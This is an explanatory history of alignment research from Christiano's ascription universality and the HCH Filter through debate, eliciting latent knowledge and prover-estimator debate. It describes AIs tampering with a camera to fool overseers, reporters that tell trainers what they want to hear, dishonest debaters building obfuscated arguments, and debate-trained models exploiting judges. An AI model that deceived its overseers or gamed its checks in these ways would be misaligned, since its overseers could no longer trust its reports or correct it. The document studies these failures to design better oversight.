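Christiano did not think the overseer could rely on a theoretical argument for why the method works. Finding one might be much harder than finding the program, a version people could follow might be much longer than the program, and some good methods may have no clear argument behind them. The overseer therefore has to learn from the program's success. It can learn fairly easily that the program predicts the market well, but it is hard to work out what the other rows mean and whether to believe them.

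Christiano hoped that a preference for simple explanations would help. A single assumption, that the real world tends to fit tables with large determinants under one labelling of the rows, would explain both why the program's rules agree with known facts and why its forecasts come true. Treating these as separate facts would require a more complicated explanation, so the overseer would come to favour the labelling and believe the other entries too. Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative", and he worried much more about opaque methods that "just work" than about AIs that design other AIs. Searching for the right labelling is also a form of reverse-engineering, and he could only hope that it would take little computation.

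### The Filter

Christiano also wanted to use universality to keep HCH safe. An HCH tree might contain 10¹⁰⁰ people, and ideas that people tend to repeat could spread through it. Selection among ideas on that scale could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. It might produce a pattern of messages that pursues its own ends, even if everyone in the tree means well.

His remedy was the Filter, a procedure in which HCH checks the transcript of its own work, meaning the record of questions, subquestions and answers behind a result. It works as follows:

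1. The Filter asks for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
2. It asks whether, in light of that argument, the transcript should count as problematic.
3. It runs this check three times and takes a majority vote.
4. If the vote goes against the transcript, the system returns a special symbol in place of the answer.

Filtered-HCH is a version of HCH that applies the Filter to every answer, including the answers to subquestions. Filtered-HCH also answers the questions that arise in the Filter. People working on the original question rely on the answers they receive from the tree, while the checkers treat the whole transcript as untrusted.

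Suppose a transcript includes a message designed to persuade anyone who reads it to pass it on. The process that produced the message "knows" why it should work. A checker that dominates this process also "knows" why, and can reject the transcript. Checkers with too small a budget might be unable to match the reasoning behind an attack, so Christiano assumed dominance at k times the budget.

Shah estimated how much the Filter would help if failures were independent. Let ε be the chance that an HCH computation with a given budget turns malicious. A check with k times the budget turns malicious with a chance of about kε, and a bad transcript gets through if two of the three checks fail. Shah put the chance of this at k²ε², leaving out a factor of 3 for the three possible pairs. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and k is 10, the risk falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁰. If k is 1,000, k²ε² is 10⁻⁶ and, on this estimate,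 the gain is gone. (The estimate is a cautious one. It leaves out the chance that the original computation was malicious in the first place, and with that included the Filter would still help at k = 1,000.)

Dai's objection matters here because k may not stay small. If understanding a computation takes the square of its budget, then k is as large as the budget. For a computation of a million steps, k would be a million, and each check would be more likely than not to turn malicious. The checks may also fail together, because an input that corrupts one could corrupt all three, and then a majority vote gives no protection. Shah thought Christiano hoped to catch such attacks with checks too small for the malicious computation to run inside them, but said he particularly did not understand this part.

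A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested a weaker Filter that would reject any computation it could not understand within kN steps. This avoids assuming that every computation can be understood within that limit, but HCH would have to give up useful reasoning as well as dangerous reasoning. If Dai was right about how much computation it takes to understand a prover like Ramanujan, the weaker Filter would reject the prover's work. The commenter did not think Christiano was proposing this version.

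### How other researchers received the idea

Shah devoted an issue of his newsletter to universality in January 2020, a year after Christiano's posts, and said he had not really understood them when he first read them. He found the argument for informed oversight the most convincing and saw it as the main reason to care about universality. Christiano's plan for preventing misbehaviour after training also made him more optimistic, because interpretability tools would only have to help an overseer that, unlike a person, can become more capable along with the AI. He withheld judgement on the Filter and wanted a concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise on top of well-meaning people.

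Shah also explained why Christiano's idealised case is easier than the practical one. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and many agents have studied different parts of it, such as neural networks or democratic institutions. A perfect optimiser can select the agent with the most important argument without extra computation, so the overseer needs about as much computation as that one agent. The overseer must still put the agent's beliefs into plain English, and Shah was unsure that this would work for something like a physics simulation. He also noticed a gap in the definition. Dominance requires only that we would trust the overseer, and we might trust it because its arguments are persuasive rather than valid.

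Few people had discussed universality by August 2020, when the alignment researcher Adam Shimi published a long explainer on it. He wrote that Shah and Hubinger both considered it one of the most exciting research ideas of recent years, "yet nobody talks about Universality". The only debate or criticism he had found on the Alignment Forum was in Shah's newsletter and Hubinger's post. He overlooked the exchange between Dai and his respondent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020) had also listed universality among the topics of an April episode with Shah and Buck Shlegeris.

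Shimi read Christiano's post as posing the open problem of finding a theory of what it means to understand a computation completely. He regarded ascription universality as a partial solution and thought the intuitions behind it mattered more than its mathematical details. He also thought universality would be strong evidence that a safe system could compete with an unsafe one, because an overseer that understood why the unsafe system worked could use the same strategy. Dai had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion because he expected that understanding to require a lot of resources. Shimi's account depends on the conjecture, which he believed, that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. But Christiano had designed the stock market example with methods in mind that might have no such explanation.

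Maggie Hayes took up the Filter in *Universality and the "Filter"* (December 2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship. She counted 60 uses of "belief" in Christiano's post and argued that the word covered several different things. She proposed replacing it with "action-shaping intelligible information", meaning facts in a system's input that help determine what it does. Identifying these facts requires a theory of causation, which she did not supply, so her version leaves open much the same question as Christiano's undefined "reasonable" ascriptions.

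Hayes illustrated the Filter with a parable. A trusted HCH team that works on social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores better on its measures than anything it has tried. A human council approves the plan, with terrible results. In a second version, the Filter consults health data and literature that the team never considered, and stops the plan after four people have turned blue. This Filter has a different task from Christiano's, which was meant to expose an attack that the malicious computation itself understands. The welfare team has no hidden plan and doesn't know what harm its proposal will do. An overseer that knew only what the team knew would miss the harm too, so the Filter in the parable needs more than dominance over the team.

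Hayes acknowledged that the Filter had no formal definition and wrote that she would "barely say it exists". One commenter asked how it improved on telling human overseers to be careful about plans that might go wrong. The commenter also asked what epistemic dominance would look like concretely, whether it would be very expensive, and how it would make anyone safer.

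## How research moved away from universality, 2020 to 2026

By the end of 2021, Christiano had turned from ascription universality to a different problem, which he expected to remain even if debate and amplification succeeded. Experiments had meanwhile exposed a weakness in debate, one of the schemes he had hoped would be universal. Nobody refuted ascription universality, though, and Christiano seems never to have announced that he was giving it up.

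### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano sought a mechanism that would let people learn anything a model knows, and referred readers to ascription universality for a definition of "what the model knows". They described experiments in which pairs of people debated physics problems before human judges, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had to be attentive but weak at physics, so the team accepted only people who, in a screening test, answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

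At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions or changed what they meant by a word halfway through. The team then required debaters to break their arguments into explicit claims, and focused the debate on one disputed claim at a time. A debater could also question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate, which exposed later changes of meaning. These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

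Suppose an experienced engineer can tell from how a program behaves that it has a security hole, but can't say where the hole is or explain to a judge how she knows. Her opponent divides the program into 1,024 parts and claims that each one is safe. Only one claim is false, but the engineer can reply only that each part has about a 0.1% chance of containing the hole. If the judge inspects one part at random, it will almost certainly be fine, and he would have to inspect 922 parts to have a 90% chance of finding the hole.

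If the program really is safe and the engineer is now defending all 1,024 parts, a dishonest opponent can give the same reply the engineer gave before. The judge hears the same two positions in both cases and has no quick way to tell the cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a method for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Each assertion can be split again in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, and nobody in the debate knows which.

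Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. In two debates, around 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The experiments changed Barnes and Christiano's view of what debate could achieve in theory. Earlier results had shown that a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any question in a large class called PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes claims whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full and for the judge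 to check. There is little need for a debate in those cases.

Debate may still be universal in Christiano's idealised sense, because idealised debaters always find the best argument and would go straight to the faulty part. The problem is with practical debate, where letting the debaters share the model's weights doesn't help if the model cannot locate the flaw. The model may know that an answer is wrong, as the engineer does, while the judge cannot learn this from the debate. The overseer then knows less than the model, which universality was supposed to rule out.

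Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to be worst for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in many examples, which an expert may be unable to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Zhu had raised a similar doubt about Ramanujan's intuitions. In the comments, one of the researchers explained that iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. Someone may break a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and it may be impossible to tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without unpacking all of it. A reader later asked whether this was the main reason interest in iterated amplification had declined so much, but received no answer.

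### Why Christiano changed direction

Earlier in 2020, Christiano had described a broader obstacle. A model that predicts what Alice will say next may contain a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Its trainers can check the predictions by waiting to hear what Alice says, but they cannot check a description of her thoughts. Christiano called this second kind of information inaccessible. If the trainers reward descriptions that sound plausible, the model may learn either to report its picture of Alice or to give whatever answer will please them, since both policies can earn the same reward.

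He did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on its own as AI systems grew more capable, because he expected that amplification would never produce some inaccessible knowledge. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up.

When a commenter asked Christiano in 2021 about his apparent loss of faith in universality, he answered that he had been discussing the same kinds of hard cases as in his universality post a year and a half earlier, and had meant to explain them more clearly rather than to announce a change of view. He also said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By that account, his optimism had already faded when he defined ascription universality in January 2019.

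These comments appeared under *My research methodology* (March 2021), where Christiano explained how he chose what to work on. He wanted training methods that could compete with ordinary machine learning and for which nobody could tell a plausible story where the AI ends up deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction. If there was even one such story, he went back to work on the method. He acknowledged that this standard might be impossible to meet, but thought it could speed up research because imagining one failure is often easier than finding out how a method behaves in practice.

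Rohin Shah asked why early objections to amplification had only now become a reason to look for a different algorithm. People had objected that amplification would struggle to reproduce flashes of brilliance, or to translate between two languages using people who each knew only one. Christiano replied that it had always been possible to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, and that he saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it.

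By then Christiano had left OpenAI. He said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, that he had left largely to work on more theoretical questions. Filan (2021) interviewed him later that year as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). When asked which important ideas in the field still lacked a public write-up, he put "epistemic competitiveness" first and called it central to his own thinking. He did not define the phrase there, but it suggests a requirement much like universality, that people supervising an AI should be able to keep up with what it knows. Among the work he was proudest of, he listed getting "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification".

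### A diamond and a camera

This led to the project on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when its trainers cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owner watches the diamond through a camera. An AI controls the building's machinery, often through sequences of actions too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence, and the AI searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

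Some action sequences tamper with the camera so that the video looks perfect while a robber steals the diamond. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the fact that the camera will stop showing the real room. In that sense, it contains information about the tampering that the video doesn't show.

An obvious remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

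- The direct translator finds out what the predictor has concluded about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way that no one could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes.

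Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would fail. One of the builder's proposals is to use debate or amplification to improve people's understanding until they can label the hard cases correctly. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed that these techniques work, so that AI assistants do scientific research and honestly describe the results.

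The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process resembling science. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. They wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, so an overseer that can catch up only by using far more doesn't qualify.

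Wei Dai had raised nearly the same objection in 2019, about how much work reverse-engineering would take. Christiano and colleagues did not prove him right, but the rules of their game required only that he might be right.

Even an overseer that found the best available picture of the world without using extra resources could still fail, because that picture might not contain concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". Christiano had met this difficulty in 2019 with the atom-by-atom simulation of Alice, and had hoped that a preference for simple explanations would help. In 2021 he and his colleagues described how such a preference could favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator, over the direct translator. The human simulator needs a model of how people think, which has a fixed size, while the direct translator has to translate the predictor's concepts into ours, which can become more complicated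 with no obvious limit as the predictor grows.

Rewarding a reporter for speed can also go wrong. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. To find out whether it is safe, the reporter has to process more of the predictor's reasoning. A reporter rewarded for speed may therefore learn to stop as soon as it has predicted what people will believe.

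None of the methods that Christiano and colleagues examined in detail worked in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### What ELK kept of universality

Like universality, ELK is meant to ensure that people are not left ignorant of something the AI knows that would change their decision, but it requires much less of them.

| | Ascription universality | Eliciting latent knowledge |
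|---|---|---|
| Who must know the facts | The overseer | The model, which must report them when asked |
| Which facts | Everything that a reasonable procedure would ascribe to the computation | Clear answers to questions that people already understand |
| How to tell whether a system knows something | Ascribe beliefs to it in every reasonable way and apply the dominance equation | Judge clear cases one at a time, without a formal definition |
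| Which systems | Any computation, including a training process | A trained model |
| Acceptable cost | A modest multiple of the computation under oversight | Slightly more than training the model without ELK |

The second row makes a large difference, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. Suppose someone has put tiny machines into Bob's brain, and they make him say "7" when he is asked for a random number. If people have no concept of such machines, "chance" would be an acceptable explanation under ELK. But if the machines make Bob answer "Paris" when he is asked for the capital of France, the AI must not claim that he is recalling something he learned at school, because that would be false in terms people understand. A universal overseer would have to know about the machines in both cases if the AI did. Christiano and colleagues thought ELK's narrower demand might be enough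 for safety, since people who remain safe and in control can work out harder questions later.

They listed signs that together make a clear case that an AI knows something, but they did not define knowledge. One sign is that a feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks a fact and the AI performs better as a result. Christiano used a similar test in his 2019 answer about the adding algorithm.

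Universality appears in a footnote, in the title of an earlier post by Christiano about HCH. The footnote lists work by him and others on possible obstacles to debate and amplification. It is attached to a sentence explaining that ARC had moved on because Christiano now thought the most severe difficulties were those that would arise even if such proposals worked. This is the closest he came to stating why he stopped working on universality, whose problems he had not solved.

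The narrower range of systems matters for Hubinger's lookup table. The SmartVault's AI forecasts the results of its plans while it is running, so a reporter can read those forecasts. If an engineer stored the chosen plans in a table and deleted the predictor, a reporter attached to the table would find no forecast of a theft. Someone would have to question the predictor before it was deleted. Christiano and colleagues considered models that train other models inside themselves and thought these might need ELK applied a second time, to the inner model, but they left that case for later.

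### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The approach to ELK that excited Christiano and colleagues most was also the vaguest. Both reporters, the translator and the simulator, would give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas the simulator makes up a story that people will find consistent. If researchers could trace the reason for the consistency through the network, they might tell the two apart. The simplest way to show that a network has some property is to run it on many inputs and check. Christiano and colleagues hoped instead for explanations based on the network's structure, such as a strong connection between a neuron for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another for "diamond in the room at 11 minutes".

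In its later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also tries to learn about a network's behaviour without relying on trial runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that holds up against attempts to fool it, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Trial runs are poorly suited to this because they can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

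The plan relies on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Its average-case form is that, for any network design and any desired precision, some method of estimating from the network's mechanism does at least as well as sampling. ARC tests the idea on one quantity and one design at a time, and reports that its methods often do far better than sampling. The average is over random instances of a design, but training does not choose a network's weights at random, so success on the average case would not by itself cover the models people use.

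If this worked, it would avoid universality's requirement that an overseer know everything the model knows. The overseer could reject a dangerous model because the estimate was too high, without learning what the model was planning.

### A partial answer to obfuscated arguments

Other researchers kept working on debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. An AI may be able to reach an answer with a short computation when the version a human can judge is too long for the AI to write out. The debaters then have to use the short version to guide them along a single path through the long one. Natural ways of doing this let a debater break a question into parts that neither side can answer.

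In June 2025, researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol that changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a smaller claim whose probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example of the program with one hidden hole, the estimator can give each of the 1,024 parts a 99.9% chance of being safe. Together, these estimates imply about one hole, which is enough to reject the claim that the program is safe. The dishonest prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but doesn't know where the hole is either. The engineer, playing the estimator, can now win without finding the hole.

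The difficulty returns when the program is safe, because a dishonest estimator can give the same 99.9%. The honest prover must then persuade a judge that the right figure for some part is 100%, and the difference may be too small for the judge to see. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,024 parts fails is not stable, so the prover would need a different argument for the program's safety, which may not exist.

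Readers disagreed about how much the work had achieved. One was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. Another replied that under the protocol an honest prover may still fail to establish a true claim, but a dishonest prover should no longer be able to win with a false one. This second reader wondered whether the first was worried that the proof shows only that a small enough estimator exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

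Experiments have also continued. A July 2026 research update reports that models trained on debate games proposed more accurate answers but also learned to exploit the judge.
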